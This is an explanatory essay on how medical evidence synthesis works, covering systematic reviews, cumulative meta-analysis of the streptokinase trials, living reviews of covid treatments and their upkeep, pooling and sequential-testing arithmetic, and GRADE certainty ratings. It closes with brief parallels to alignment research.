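# Keeping a fast-moving research field's evidence synthesized and trustworthy

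## Why evidence needs synthesis, and how a systematic review works

Evidence synthesis means finding the studies that bear on a question, judging how far to trust each one, and combining their results into a single account. Its main product is the systematic review, which follows a protocol written in advance to find, select, appraise and combine all studies on a question. Many systematic reviews contain a meta-analysis, which statistically combines results from several studies into one estimate. Medicine has practiced evidence synthesis longest. Medical researchers developed the methods from the 1970s onward because doctors could not read all the studies relevant to their work, and the experts who read on their behalf were missing important evidence. Alignment researchers, who aim to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend and to detect when they do not, also publish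 quickly but have much less in place for synthesizing evidence.

### The heart-attack trials

Between 1959 and 1988, researchers ran 33 randomized trials of streptokinase, a drug that dissolves blood clots, in people having heart attacks. (A randomized trial assigns each participant by chance to the treatment or to a comparison group, so only luck and the treatment can make the groups differ.) The early trials were small, and a small trial can easily miss a real benefit. In *Cumulative meta-analysis of therapeutic trials for myocardial infarction*, Lau, Antman and colleagues (1992) arranged the trials by date and redid the meta-analysis after adding each one. They called this cumulative meta-analysis.

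The benefit was visible by 1973, when eight trials with 2,432 patients gave a pooled odds ratio for death of 0.74 (95 percent confidence interval 0.59 to 0.92). An odds ratio divides the odds of dying with the drug by the odds of dying without it, so 1 would mean no effect, and this whole interval lies below 1. Researchers went on to enroll another 34,542 patients in 25 more trials, which narrowed the interval but hardly changed the estimate. *Randomised trial of intravenous streptokinase, oral aspirin, both, or neither* (ISIS-2 Collaborative Group, 1988) reports the largest of these, ISIS-2, which ran in 417 hospitals. Within five weeks, 791 of the 8,592 patients on streptokinase had died of vascular causes, against 1,029 of 8,595 without it. Those counts give an odds ratio of about 0.75, close to the 0.74 pooled from the eight trials available in 1973.

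In a companion paper, *A comparison of results of meta-analyses of randomized control trials*, Antman, Lau and colleagues (1992) compared the accumulating trials with the advice doctors were reading in general medical texts and review articles. The experts often left out important advances or recommended them late, and some kept recommending treatments that did not improve survival or might do harm. According to the paper's figures, quoted by Rennie and Chalmers (2009) in the James Lind Library's *Systematic reviews of clinical trials*, it took 13 years after a meta-analysis could have shown that clot-dissolving drugs worked for more than half of the experts to recommend them. For antiplatelet drugs such as aspirin, the delay was 10 years. The 1987 edition of the *Oxford Textbook of Medicine* still described the benefit of dissolving clots as unproven, five years after a published systematic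 review had found that it reduced deaths.

The case became a standard argument for synthesis, but part of it is now disputed. *Intravenous streptokinase for myocardial infarction* (Boesen and Gluud, 2024) reanalyzed the old data with Trial Sequential Analysis, a method that requires stronger evidence when analysts repeatedly test the same accumulating data. By this analysis, the evidence became conclusive only during a trial called ISAM, and the two giant trials of the 1980s had both begun before ISAM was published. The paper also found that the largest of the earlier trials differed seriously in method and had high risks of bias, so by present standards nobody should have pooled them. Boesen and Gluud work at the unit that developed the method, and *Updating a review* (Cumpston and Flemyng, 2024) explains that sequential statistics are discouraged for most updated reviews in the handbook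 of Cochrane, the international network that has prepared and maintained reviews of health care since 1993. But the finding about bias does not depend on the statistics. It undercuts the claim that the later trials were a waste, and it moves the date at which a careful reader should have been convinced from 1973 into the 1980s. It does less to excuse the experts, because by 1992, long after both giant trials had finished, Antman and Lau's team could still count 14 reviews that omitted the treatment or called it experimental.

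*Accumulating Research*, a survey of many cumulative meta-analyses, found repeated cases like that of streptokinase, where researchers kept assigning patients to a placebo after a review of the existing trials could have shown that the treatment worked.

### The steps of a systematic review

Pooling is one step among several, and most of the others exist to stop reviewers from pooling the wrong things.

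Reviewers first specify which people, treatment, comparison and outcomes their question covers. If the question is loose, they can decide what counts as relevant after seeing the results. A broad question can also make the review too large to maintain. Cochrane once had a single review of all treatments for shoulder pain. It grew unwieldy, so the authors split it by type of treatment, and later had to split the physiotherapy part again.

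Next they write a protocol and make it public, often in a registry such as PROSPERO, before they fully know what the studies found. The protocol guards against changing the plan to suit the results. One trial may report pain on two scales at four points in time, and the results can differ a great deal depending on which a reviewer picks, as Li, Higgins and Deeks (2024) point out in *Collecting data*. Reviewers who choose afterward can usually find the answer they hoped for. A public protocol also lets readers compare the plan with the finished review and shows other teams that someone is already working on the question. Many reviewers skip this step or don't report it. Cumpston, Lasserson and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting the review*, cite a random sample of 300 reviews from November 2020, of which fewer than half gave any information about a protocol or registration.

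The next step is the search, which guards against a convenience sample of studies that the reviewer already knows or that appeared in prominent journals. Journal articles can omit outcomes, especially harms, and some trials never become articles. Reviewers therefore also search registers of planned trials, conference abstracts, regulators' files and preprints, which are papers made public before peer review. Hair, Wilson and colleagues (2023), in *Systematic online living evidence summaries*, list the neglect of preprint servers among the reasons why reviews miss evidence. Reviews also miss evidence because of their search terms. In two ongoing reviews of animal models of Alzheimer's disease, searches of titles, abstracts and keywords missed 82 percent and 69 percent of the relevant papers, which reviewers found only by searching full texts.

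A wide search returns mostly irrelevant records, sometimes tens of thousands of them. Two people independently screen the records for eligibility, first by title and abstract and then by reading the full text of those that remain, so that one tired or opinionated reader cannot exclude a study unnoticed. Screeners still miss some eligible studies. Hair and colleagues report that in a review of laboratory experiments on cells, human screeners wrongly excluded 14 percent of the relevant studies at the title-and-abstract stage.

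Three measures describe how well a screener, human or software, performs. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of eligible papers that the screener keeps. Specificity is the share of ineligible papers that the screener rejects, and precision is the share of kept papers that are eligible. Suppose a search returns 10,000 records, of which 100 are eligible, and a screener keeps 95 of those along with 495 of the 9,900 ineligible ones. Sensitivity and specificity are both 95 percent, but precision is only 16 percent, because 495 of the 590 kept papers are ineligible. Reviewers usually accept low precision because a wrongly kept paper takes only a few minutes to rule out at the full-text stage, while a wrongly rejected one will probably never be recovered.

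The next step is data extraction, in which reviewers copy each study's methods and results into a structured form for analysis. They have to match reports to studies as they go, because one trial often yields several papers, and treating these as separate trials counts the same patients twice. This mistake is easy to make when the papers list different authors first. For example, *Effects of double data extraction on errors in evidence synthesis*, which reports a trial of data extraction, appeared as a preprint by Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2023) and then under the same title in a journal, by Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025). To catch copying errors, Cochrane requires at least two people to extract outcome data independently and to agree in advance on how to settle disagreements. Its current standards call the same procedure highly desirable for descriptive details of the studies.

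Li and colleagues cite an investigation that found errors by human extractors in 20 of 34 reviews. *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI* (Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner, 2026) reports errors in around 15 percent of extracted items, mostly minor ones such as rounding. Zhu and colleagues summarize two earlier randomized trials that compared independent double extraction with extraction by one person and a check by another. The error rates were 14.5 against 17.7 percent in the first trial and 15 against 16 percent in the second, so the extra labor reduced errors only slightly.

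Zhu and colleagues' own trial found much higher error rates. They asked 100 postgraduate students in China to copy four numbers from each of 20 published trials: the patients in each group, and how many in each group had suffered a given adverse event. Working alone, the students made an error in 65 percent of the drug trials and 60 percent of the trials of other treatments. After they cross-checked their work in pairs, the rates were still 45 and 40 percent. These rates are higher than the 15 percent figure partly because one wrong number out of four is enough to count the whole trial as wrong. If 15 percent of numbers were wrong and the errors fell independently, about 48 percent of trials would contain at least one. The rest of the gap may be because the students were reading in a second language in a classroom, or because they were students. But the investigators chose students because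 they do much of the extraction in published reviews. Anyone who compares a machine with human extractors should start from rates like these rather than assume that people extract data perfectly.

Copying a study's data accurately doesn't correct flaws in the study, so reviewers also appraise the risk of bias, the chance that a study's design or conduct pushed its result away from the truth. For randomized trials, Cochrane's tool covers five sources of bias. The randomization may have failed to produce comparable groups. Patients or doctors may have departed from the assigned treatment. Outcomes may be missing for some participants. The people measuring outcomes may have known which treatment each participant received. Finally, the investigators may have chosen which of several results to report. Pooling biased trials can produce a very precise estimate that is still wrong, and Boesen and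 Gluud find the appraisal of bias inadequate in the streptokinase story.

The reviewers pool the results only after that, usually by taking an average that gives more weight to the more precise studies. Pooling guards against misreading a series of small, inconclusive trials as failures, which is roughly what happened with streptokinase. Reviewers then rate the certainty of the evidence, meaning their confidence that the estimate is close enough to the truth to rely on, most often with a system called GRADE. They do this so that readers don't mistake an estimate with a narrow confidence interval for a settled fact.

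The last step is to write the report. Cochrane's authors follow PRISMA 2020, a checklist of what a review must disclose, from the search strategy to the funding, so that others can check and repeat the review. In the sample of 300 reviews, at least a fifth left out basic details such as the years searched or the source of funding. A full report does not fix a badly conducted review, as Cumpston and colleagues note, but it lets outsiders see that the review was badly conducted.

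### How long a review takes and how fast it ages

This process is slow. In *Half of Cochrane reviews were published more than 2 years after the protocol*, Andersen, Gülen and colleagues (2020) found a median of two years between the protocol and the finished review. For 11 percent of reviews it was more than five years, and reviews had been taking longer in the most recent five years. The search is also already old when the review comes out. In *Are systematic reviews up-to-date at the time of publication?*, Beller, Chen and colleagues (2013) found a median of eight months between the last search and publication, and only 47 percent of abstracts in their sample gave the date of that search.

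The classic estimate comes from *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?* (Shojania, Sampson and colleagues, 2007), which followed 100 reviews published between 1995 and 2005. A review counted as due for an update when newer trials changed the statistical significance of a main result or of an effect on deaths, changed the size of such an effect by at least half, or revealed something else, such as a harm, that would affect a doctor's decision. The median time to that point was 5.5 years, but 23 percent of the reviews reached it within two years, 15 percent within one year, and 7 percent before they were published. Reviews of heart and circulatory treatments became due for an update at 2.7 times the rate of the others.

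Many systematic reviews go years without an update. Hoffmeyer, Andersen and colleagues (2021), in *Most Cochrane reviews have not been updated for more than 5 years*, examined all 7,931 reviews in Cochrane's database in August 2020. Some 55 percent had first appeared before March 2015, and 88 percent of those had not been updated for at least five and a half years. Bashir, Surian and Dunn (2018), in *Time-to-update of systematic reviews relative to the availability of new evidence*, looked at 204 reviews from 2010 that had a meta-analysis of their main outcome and had since been updated. The conclusion changed in 8 of them, and 111 had no new trials to add to that meta-analysis. Most old reviews are therefore probably still right, but readers can't tell from age alone which ones are not. For this reason, Cochrane suggests continually updated reviews, which it calls living systematic reviews,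 mainly for important questions on which new studies appear often and could change the answer.

Alignment research has the same problem, but worse. Researchers release much of it as preprints or as posts on AI companies' websites, and few people write systematic reviews of it. Unlike drugs, the models it studies also keep changing. Streptokinase was the same substance in 1988 as in 1973, so reviewers could combine the trials. An experiment on a language model tests one version of one model, and developers replace their models within months. A review that took two years, the median for Cochrane, would cover models that most people had stopped using, and readers would still have to find out whether the results held for current ones.

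## Living reviews of covid-19 treatments

Julian Elliott and colleagues proposed living systematic reviews, which are continually updated, in 2014, but few teams produced any before 2020, according to Natarajan, Harshini and colleagues (2026) in *Scope, Prospects, and Limitations of Living Systematic Reviews in Medical Literature*. When covid-19 emerged, nobody knew how to treat it, and there was soon more research on it than anyone could read. By the end of February 2022, five databases held over 314,000 articles and preprints about the disease, and about 14,500 more were arriving each month, as Heron, Buitrago-Garcia and colleagues (2023) report in *How to update a living systematic review and keep it alive*.

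Several groups tried to keep up with the drug trials. Researchers at Cochrane France and partner institutions ran the COVID-NMA project from Paris, mapping the registered trials and posting their analyses on a public website. A team led from McMaster University in Canada kept a living review of drug treatments in the medical journal *BMJ*, and the panel for the World Health Organization's (WHO) treatment guideline used it as evidence. The Pan American Health Organization's living review, which Natarajan and colleagues describe, grew from 44 studies of 18 treatments in April 2020 to 924 randomized trials of 305 treatments after 48 updates.

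The McMaster review was a network meta-analysis, the "NMA" in the other project's name. Doctors wanted to know which drug to choose, but most trials compared a drug with standard care rather than with another drug. A network meta-analysis estimates how drug A would do against drug B by taking the difference between their effects relative to standard care. This works only if the two sets of trials enrolled similar patients and gave similar standard care. With covid that was often doubtful, because the virus and the usual treatment both changed within months.

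### How living mode works

Cochrane (2019) published its rules for living reviews in December 2019, just before the pandemic. Its founders had wanted every review kept current, but the organization conceded in the guidance that this had "proven impossible in practice". It therefore reserved living reviews for questions that meet three criteria. The question must be a priority for decision-makers. The existing evidence must leave important uncertainty, since a finding already rated high-certainty is unlikely to change. And studies that could change the conclusion must be on the way.

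In 2020 nearly every question about treating covid met all three criteria for a living review. Laserson (2026), Cochrane's deputy editor in chief, used covid to illustrate the criteria in his slides on *Cochrane's work on living evidence synthesis*. A question can stop meeting them, for example when doctors abandon a drug or a large trial settles the matter. Cochrane therefore treats living mode as a phase that a review enters and leaves, and keeps the word "living" out of review titles.

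To make a living review, a team first produces a baseline review by the usual methods, then searches the main databases and trial registers every month. If they find nothing new, the editor updates a note to readers with the date of the latest search. They can defer a study that is unlikely to matter if the protocol allows this and the editors agree, and the note then includes the number of studies waiting. If they find a study that is likely to change the conclusions, they start a full update, and the note includes a warning that one is coming. The monthly searches continue during the update, so a team can be answering peer reviewers about one version while analyzing data for the next and screening papers for the one after that.

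The protocol must state what will trigger a new version. Cochrane prefers an update whenever new evidence is likely to change the conclusions, but it accepts a fixed schedule, such as every four months, where many new studies are expected. It has set no numerical threshold for an important change. Authors consider whether the certainty rating or the direction of the effect would change, and whether a serious new harm has emerged. They can predict the impact of a new study or add its data and rerun the analysis. Rerunning the analysis is safer but saves little work, because authors must first extract the data and appraise the risk of bias.

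Millard, Synnot and colleagues (2019), in *Feasibility and acceptability of living systematic reviews*, followed six early teams, three of them at Cochrane, through a pilot in 2017 and 2018. The teams worked in quite different ways. One team, reviewing the neurological effects of the Zika virus, searched three databases automatically every day, listed new studies on a website, and planned to publish a new version every six months. Researchers working on two reviews of brain injury searched every three months and planned to publish a new version only if the conclusions changed, and at most once a year.

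Each republished Cochrane review has its own citation, so readers can tell which version a guideline relied on. At F1000Research, according to the publisher's *How to Publish* pages, whether a new version needs another round of peer review depends on the outcome of the search. Version histories also have to record changes of method. Natarajan and colleagues discuss a living review of psoriasis drugs that switched to a revised tool for judging risk of bias. After the switch, 45 percent of the trials changed category for the main measure of skin clearance, and 60 percent did for serious adverse events. Someone who compared the two versions without knowing about the switch could easily have thought new evidence had caused the changes.

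Old studies cause a related problem. Cochrane asks review authors to plan for evidence that is no longer useful, such as evidence on a drug that regulators no longer license. Covid evidence went out of date quickly. Antibody drugs that worked against early variants stopped working well against later ones, so a pooled average over all the trials could show a benefit that no current patient would get.

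A living guideline builds on such reviews. In *The Living Guidelines Handbook* (2022), the Australian Living Evidence Consortium recommends updating each recommendation separately, so a panel can revise its advice on one drug without reopening the rest. The consortium's working standard is to search for evidence every three months and review the recommendations every six. Some recommendations can stay static, as long as the panel says which ones and why. In a traditional guideline, the panel sets the scope at the start, searches once, and seeks approval once at the end. A living panel has to stay together, reorder its questions as the evidence changes, and get approval repeatedly. It also needs to agree with the reviewers on how large a change in the evidence should prompt it to reconsider a recommendation. The Australian covid guideline had reached version 57 by 2022.

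### The arithmetic of an update

Pooling is the easy part of an update. For each trial, reviewers take the logarithm of the risk ratio, which is the risk of dying with the drug divided by the risk without it. On the log scale, zero means no effect and negative numbers mean fewer deaths. Each estimate comes with a standard error, which measures its uncertainty and shrinks as the trial gets larger. The usual method, inverse-variance weighting, gives each trial a weight of one over its squared standard error:

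weight of trial i: wᵢ = 1 / SEᵢ²

pooled log risk ratio = Σ(wᵢ × yᵢ) / Σwᵢ

standard error of the pooled estimate = 1 / √Σwᵢ

Here yᵢ is the log risk ratio in trial i, and Σ sums over all the trials. Suppose a living review of a drug includes two trials, and then the results of a third, much larger trial come out.

| | Log risk ratio | Standard error | Weight | Weight × log risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
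| Trial 1 | −0.30 | 0.20 | 25 | −7.5 |
| Trial 2 | −0.10 | 0.10 | 100 | −10.0 |
| Trial 3 (new) | 0.00 | 0.05 | 400 | 0.0 |

The first two trials give a pooled log risk ratio of −17.5 / 125 = −0.14, with a standard error of 1/√125 = 0.089. The 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side. This corresponds to a risk ratio of 0.87, with an interval from 0.73 to 1.04, so the drug seems to cut deaths by about 13 percent but may do nothing. The third trial raises the total weight to 525 and changes the pooled estimate to −17.5 / 525 = −0.033, with a standard error of 0.044. The risk ratio is now 0.97 (0.89 to 1.05). The apparent benefit has shrunk to 3 percent, and a reduction of more than about 11 percent looks unlikely.

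The update needed only two running totals from the old analysis, 125 and −17.5, and a few seconds of arithmetic. Both intervals include a risk ratio of 1, so a team whose trigger for republishing was a gain or loss of statistical significance would have left the old version in place. Its readers would have gone on thinking that the drug might well prevent one death in eight.

This calculation assumes that all the trials estimate the same underlying effect. When reviewers doubt that, they use a random-effects model, which estimates how much the true effects vary between trials and adds that variance to each trial's own, making the weights more equal. In the example, the most common version of the model lowers the new trial's share of the weight from 76 to 64 percent and gives a risk ratio of 0.95 (0.84 to 1.07). This is slightly more favorable to the drug, but only because the small trials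 count for more. When a network meta-analysis compares two drugs by subtracting one estimated effect from the other, the variances of the two estimates add. If each drug's effect against standard care has a standard error of 0.10, the comparison between the drugs has a standard error of 0.14.

Because the weights depend only on precision, an invented trial counts as much as an honest one with the same standard error. This is how unreliable preprints distorted reviews of ivermectin. Early reports can also mislead in a milder way. Natarajan and colleagues cite a living network meta-analysis of covid treatments in which the reviewers used conference abstracts to pool data when they would otherwise have had too little. Only 7 percent of the abstracts met high reporting standards, and including the abstracts changed the estimates in more than half of the comparisons.

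### Repeated testing

Frequent updates raise the risk of a false positive. A single test at the 5 percent level has a 5 percent chance of finding an effect when there is none, and each further test of the growing data adds to that chance. If a useless drug's results come in at a steady rate and a reviewer tests them at two equally spaced points, the chance that at least one test is significant is about 8 percent. With five tests it is about 14 percent, and with ten about 19 percent. Five independent tests would give 23 percent, but these tests share most of their data, so their errors overlap. The chance keeps rising with each added test, and with an unlimited number of tests a false positive is certain.

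Sequential methods control this by requiring stronger evidence at each look, especially early on. The ordinary test calls a result significant when the estimate is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. A standard rule for five looks, O'Brien-Fleming, raises that threshold to 4.56 at the first look, 3.23 at the second, 2.63 at the third, 2.28 at the fourth and 2.04 at the last, which keeps the chance of a false positive over the whole series at 5 percent. Trial Sequential Analysis, the method behind the disputed reading of the streptokinase trials, applies similar boundaries to meta-analysis. It first calculates how many patients the pooled trials need to detect an effect of a chosen size, then sets the boundaries according to how much of that total has accumulated.

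Natarajan and colleagues describe three other methods and a survey of 51 studies in which no method proved best in every setting. Most of the work covers comparisons of two treatments. There is much less guidance for network meta-analysis, which covid reviewers relied on.

Cochrane discourages sequential methods for most updates and rules them out for a review's main analyses and conclusions. Thomas, Askie and colleagues (2022), who set out this advice in the Cochrane handbook chapter *Prospective approaches to accumulating evidence*, allowed them for a series of trials that researchers had planned together in advance. The argument is that readers need the best current estimate and its uncertainty, and neither depends on how many times the evidence was analysed before. Cochrane also tells reviewers not to use significance to sort treatments into those that work and those that don't, and a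 reviewer who never does this can't wrongly declare a treatment effective on that basis, which is the false positive that sequential methods guard against. A practical objection is that reviewers control neither the number of trials nor their timing, whereas the people who run a trial can schedule their looks at the data and stop when they cross a boundary.

This seems right for a review that only informs, because a false positive will usually disappear as more trials report. But some reviews lead directly to decisions that stop new data from coming in. If a WHO panel recommends a drug because of a false positive, doctors may think it unethical to give anyone a placebo, and then no later trial will correct the mistake. Natarajan and colleagues make roughly the same distinction. They consider adjustment unnecessary when a review offers the best current evidence, but potentially important when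 a protocol ties the review to a stopping rule, as in a living guideline or a decision on reimbursement. Few covid reviews came out often enough for the problem to arise.

### How long the reviews lasted

Cochrane published 25 living reviews on covid. De Silva, Turner and McDonald (2025) checked them in June 2023 for *Cochrane's COVID‐19 Living Systematic Reviews* and found that 13 had no updates, eight had one, and only four had more than one. Six reviews were meant to be updated every four to six months, and one kept to that schedule. New versions typically came out more than a year after the previous one.

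De Silva and colleagues compared the 16 reviews of treatment or prevention still in living mode with the list of trials behind the Australian covid guideline. The list held 241 trials that fit the reviews' criteria. The reviews had dealt with 118 of these and listed four as awaiting assessment. The other 119 were missing. The typical review covered five trials and lacked six. Of the missing trials, 69 had appeared after the latest version of the review, and these had over 22,000 participants in total. Nearly all the others came out between the review's submission and its publication.

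The conclusions may still have been right despite the missing trials. The study did not add those trials to the meta-analyses, and most of the review authors interviewed thought their conclusions still held. But there is some reason to doubt this. Of the 12 reviews that were updated, eight reported whether their conclusions had changed, and in six of those they had. Teams may have updated the reviews that most needed it, so the same proportion may not hold for the rest. Readers could not tell which reviews they could still rely on, because only one of the 20 still in living mode gave access to studies found after publication. One author told the interviewers, "We do not need further updates, but there is no way to show that".

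Covid reviews outside Cochrane did no better. Heron and colleagues searched WHO's covid database in November 2022 and found 97 reviews that called themselves living. Only 34 had a second version anywhere, even as a preprint or on a website. Later reviews were less likely to have been updated. Seven of the nine from the first half of 2020 had an update, compared with seven of the 22 from the first half of 2021, although teams had had at least sixteen months to update those. The reviews also duplicated each other a lot, with four on rapid antigen tests and four on vaccine effectiveness. None of the 97 teams had clearly announced that its review was over.

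The pattern also appears outside the pandemic. Natarajan and colleagues summarize a survey of 76 living reviews with 279 published versions. The median review had two versions, meaning one update. The average was nearly four, so a minority of persistent teams must have produced most of the output. Among the reviews with a fixed schedule, 42 percent had gone more than three times the planned interval without an update, and none of the 76 carried a notice of retirement. A follow-up that extended the survey to 168 reviews again found very uneven timing.

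*Compliance with existing standards*, a separate audit by Golob, Leinberger-Jabari and colleagues (July 2026), examined whether these reviews should have been living at all. It covered all 23 Cochrane living reviews that existed in June 2022 and a random 23 of the 113 from elsewhere. Ten of the Cochrane reviews clearly met the three criteria for making a review living, and six followed all of Cochrane's guidance on methods. None of the non-Cochrane reviews did either. The audit relied on what the reviews reported, so some probably met criteria they never mentioned, and teams outside Cochrane had no obligation to follow its rules. These caveats don't easily explain why clinical guidelines had cited only 10 of the 46 reviews, even though priority for decisions is one of the three criteria. In a small second search, for reviews from 2025 and the first days of 2026, four of five Cochrane reviews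 and one of five from elsewhere met the three criteria. These results hint at improvement, but ten reviews are too few to establish it.

### Why teams stopped

Workload is the obvious possible explanation. In the pilot that Millard and colleagues studied, two to four authors maintained each review. Teams screened between three and 300 citations a month, and each review took its authors between five minutes and 32 hours a month. Cochrane's information specialists, who ran the searches, added between half an hour and six hours. These are modest amounts, and the participants were optimistic. But only one review came out in a new version during the pilot, so the study mostly measured the work of monitoring for new evidence and provides little information about the work of incorporating it. The Zika team had 101 studies in its baseline review and found another 96 before the pilot ended.

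Covid greatly increased the work of keeping a living review current. Heron and colleagues ran one on infections without symptoms. Their first search, in March 2020, returned 89 records, the next two returned 230 and 688, and the one in February 2021 returned 4,213. This was too much for the core team of seven, so they recruited twenty volunteers, each with some experience of systematic reviews and willing to give at least three hours a month, and wrote software to fetch and assign the records. They also narrowed the question, dropping small studies of single families and studies of hospital patients, who were more likely to have symptoms. A team can narrow a review's scope without changing its search, but if it widens the scope it has to search the old literature again. Their question was also harder to search than most because databases label observational studies poorly, unlike randomized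 trials.

Workload is only part of the explanation. De Silva and colleagues had submission dates for 32 versions of the Cochrane reviews. Cochrane took three months or less to publish 18 of the 19 versions submitted before October 2021. It took longer than that for all 13 submitted later, and more than six months for ten of them. An author who has just waited half a year for an update to be published has little reason to begin another. In interviews, authors also mentioned lost funding, waning commitment, and the return to normal clinical work. The interviews covered only six people, all based in Europe, but between them they had worked on 14 of the 25 reviews.

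The efforts that lasted had institutions behind them: the Pan American Health Organization and, for the Australian guideline, a national taskforce. One interviewed author said her reviews were used most in her own country, where her team was connected to the national covid guideline. Another said readers treated hers as just another study. These few successes can't show that institutional backing made the efforts last, and a guideline with 57 versions may well have had money that a university team lacked. Still, it is easier to keep paying for updates when a panel is waiting for them.

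### Ending reviews, and planning them before the results

The easiest remedy is a rule for stopping. Cochrane already asks for one in the protocol, but only six of its 25 covid reviews gave criteria for leaving living mode. The natural rule reverses the entry criteria, so that a review leaves living mode when the question no longer matters to anyone, the answer is secure, or no relevant trials are in progress. Several covid reviews plainly qualified, and some of their authors told De Silva and colleagues that doctors no longer used the treatment. A dated notice saying so would have taken an afternoon to prepare and let readers tell a finished review from an abandoned one.

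Some questions may not need pooled estimates yet, or at all. An evidence map lists the studies on a topic by treatment and outcome, so readers can see where research exists and where it is missing. In July 2025 Cochrane announced pilots of two living maps, on preventing dengue and on reducing deaths among newborns. Mappers still have to search for and screen studies, but they can skip much of the data extraction and the statistics. However, doctors can't learn from a map whether a treatment works. Maps are probably most useful for showing which questions have enough trials to justify a review.

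Prospective meta-analysis changes the order of work more thoroughly, because reviewers find the relevant trials while they are still running and agree with the investigators on outcomes, methods and the date of the analysis before anyone knows the results. Seidler, Godolphin and colleagues (2026) explain in Cochrane's current handbook chapter, *Prospective, collaborative approaches to meta-analysis*, that knowing the published results can bias even a review's protocol. Reviewers may also start a review because a striking trial has just come out, while less striking ones are still unpublished. Because the investigators take part, they can also measure the same outcomes in the same way.

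WHO used this approach for covid after learning how many separate trials were testing the same drugs in hospital patients. It set up a working group, REACT, to plan meta-analyses with the trials' investigators. The group's first meta-analysis, in September 2020, pooled seven trials of corticosteroids in 1,703 critically ill patients and found an odds ratio for death of 0.66. The investigators supplied their results directly, so the group did not have to wait for each trial to be published in a journal. WHO recommended the drugs for severe and critical covid on the day the analysis came out.

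In a variant called FAME (Framework for Adaptive Meta-analysis), reviewers estimate how much information the known trials will eventually produce and when, then schedule the analysis for the earliest date on which it would be reliable. They ask whether the available trials have enough patients to detect the effect, and whether these trials make up most of the evidence that will ever exist. In the worked example, the first two trials accounted for 125 of an eventual 525 units of weight, or 24 percent. A team that had found the third trial in a register would have known that three quarters of the evidence was still to come, and could have waited instead of announcing a 13 percent reduction. For a living review, this replaces many routine updates with one or two, done when there is enough evidence for a reliable result. In another variant, ALL-IN, investigators instead share patient data continuously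 so that the analysis is always current.

Both variants depend on the cooperation of investigators, who may refuse to join or deliver late, and confidentiality agreements take time. Seidler and colleagues warn that an early analysis can exaggerate a benefit if the trials that finish first are the favorable ones, particularly when some stopped early because of good results. They advise reviewers to name the trials in advance and wait for them where possible. Cochrane has published few prospective meta-analyses, partly because it designed its procedures around finished studies.

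Other proposals aim to reduce duplicated work. Four teams reviewing the same antigen tests each had to find, screen and extract data from many of the same papers. During the pandemic, WHO, Cochrane and others maintained shared databases of covid studies, which spared review teams some of the searching. Pooling searches also finds more studies. Natarajan and colleagues report that three groups combined their collections on treatments for long covid and ended up with 102 eligible trials, only about a quarter of which all three searches had found independently. Cochrane is now extending the principle of sharing to results. According to its *For authors* page, it expects new reviews of treatments to use "study centric data", meaning that authors record results study by study and the software builds the analyses from them. If other teams can reuse those records, each study needs careful extraction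 only once. Laserson went further in his slides, asking whether the Cochrane Library could itself become a living repository of studies, syntheses and summaries, and whether publishing is compatible with accumulating evidence at all. The second question is fair, given how long finished updates waited at Cochrane after October 2021. AI tools that screen papers and extract data may reduce the remaining work.

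Standards for living reviews have come last. *Best Practice Methods for Living Evidence Synthesis in Health Care* reports a Delphi survey, in which experts rate statements over several rounds, with the wording revised between rounds. Between January and April 2025, a panel of 29 considered 23 statements and reached at least 80 percent agreement on 19. Twelve of the 19 concern how to run a review, including its funding and resources, and others cover publication and version history. Only one covers how to implement or appraise the finished review. The organizers recruited people from groups that produce or support living reviews, who may be more likely than guideline panels or funders to think the format is worth the resources it takes. On 10 November 2026, Cochrane announced its handbook's first chapter on living reviews, almost seven years after the guidance that most of its covid teams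 had been unable to follow.

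## How certainty is graded, shown on the 2023 Cochrane mask review

An up-to-date review can still leave readers unsure how far to trust it. In January 2023 Cochrane updated its review of masks, hand washing and other physical measures against respiratory viruses. Columnists reported that it had proved masks useless, Cochrane's editor-in-chief called that reading inaccurate, and the lead author complained that Cochrane had abandoned its own researchers. Much of the argument was about a few words describing how certain the evidence was, which the reviewers had chosen using GRADE.

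### The GRADE system

GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) dates from 2004 and has four levels of certainty. High certainty means reviewers are very confident that the true effect is close to their estimate. Moderate certainty means the true effect is probably close to the estimate but could be substantially different. Low certainty means reviewers have limited confidence in the estimate, and very low certainty means the true effect is likely to be substantially different from it.

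Evidence from randomized trials starts at high certainty, while evidence from observational studies, in which researchers compare people who happened to get a treatment with people who did not, starts at low. Observational evidence starts lower because people who choose a treatment may be healthier or more careful than those who don't, and statistical adjustment can remove only the differences that researchers measured.

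Reviewers then look for five kinds of problem, each of which can lower the rating by one level or sometimes two. One is risk of bias, which reviewers have already assessed for each study. Inconsistency means the studies' results differ and reviewers can't explain why. Indirectness means the studies' people, treatments or outcomes differ from those in the question, as when reviewers use trials in nurses to advise shoppers. Imprecision means the confidence interval is too wide to support one conclusion.

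The fifth problem, publication bias, is the hardest to judge because reviewers have to guess at studies they can't see. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an investigation of 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. The agency considered 38 of them positive, and investigators published 37 of those. Of the other 36, 22 were never published and 11 were published as if they had been positive. A reader of the journals would therefore have seen 51 trials, 48 of them apparently positive, although the agency considered only about half of the 74 positive. None of the five categories directly addresses possibly fabricated trials, a problem that arose with ivermectin.

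Reviewers can also raise a rating, mainly for observational studies without serious flaws. *Guidance to best tools and practices for systematic reviews* lists the three standard reasons. The first is a large effect, which confounding alone rarely produces. In observational studies of sudden infant death, for example, the odds of death were 4.46 times as high for babies who slept on their fronts as for those who slept on their backs. The second is a dose-response gradient, where more of the treatment goes with more of the effect. The third is that any remaining confounding would have hidden the effect rather than created it, as when sicker patients got the drug and still did better.

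Reviewers rate certainty for each outcome, such as death or pain, rather than for each paper, because the same trial can provide strong evidence on one outcome and weak evidence on another. If doctors know who received the drug, that can influence how they assess a patient's pain, but it can't affect whether they record the patient as dead. Patients may also stop answering quality-of-life questionnaires while investigators can still find out whether they are alive. Because trials measure different things, each outcome in a review has its own set of trials, pooled estimate and interval.

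### What Core GRADE changed

Gordon Guyatt, a methodologist at McMaster University, explained in *Why Core GRADE is needed* (2025) that GRADE needed a shorter version because its guidance had spread across many papers over 20 years, and some were out of date. He and his colleagues published this version, Core GRADE, in seven papers in the *BMJ* in spring 2025. It covers comparisons of one treatment with one alternative, so it does not cover the network meta-analyses that covid reviewers relied on. The working group that maintains GRADE has not formally endorsed Core GRADE and has launched its own GRADE Book.

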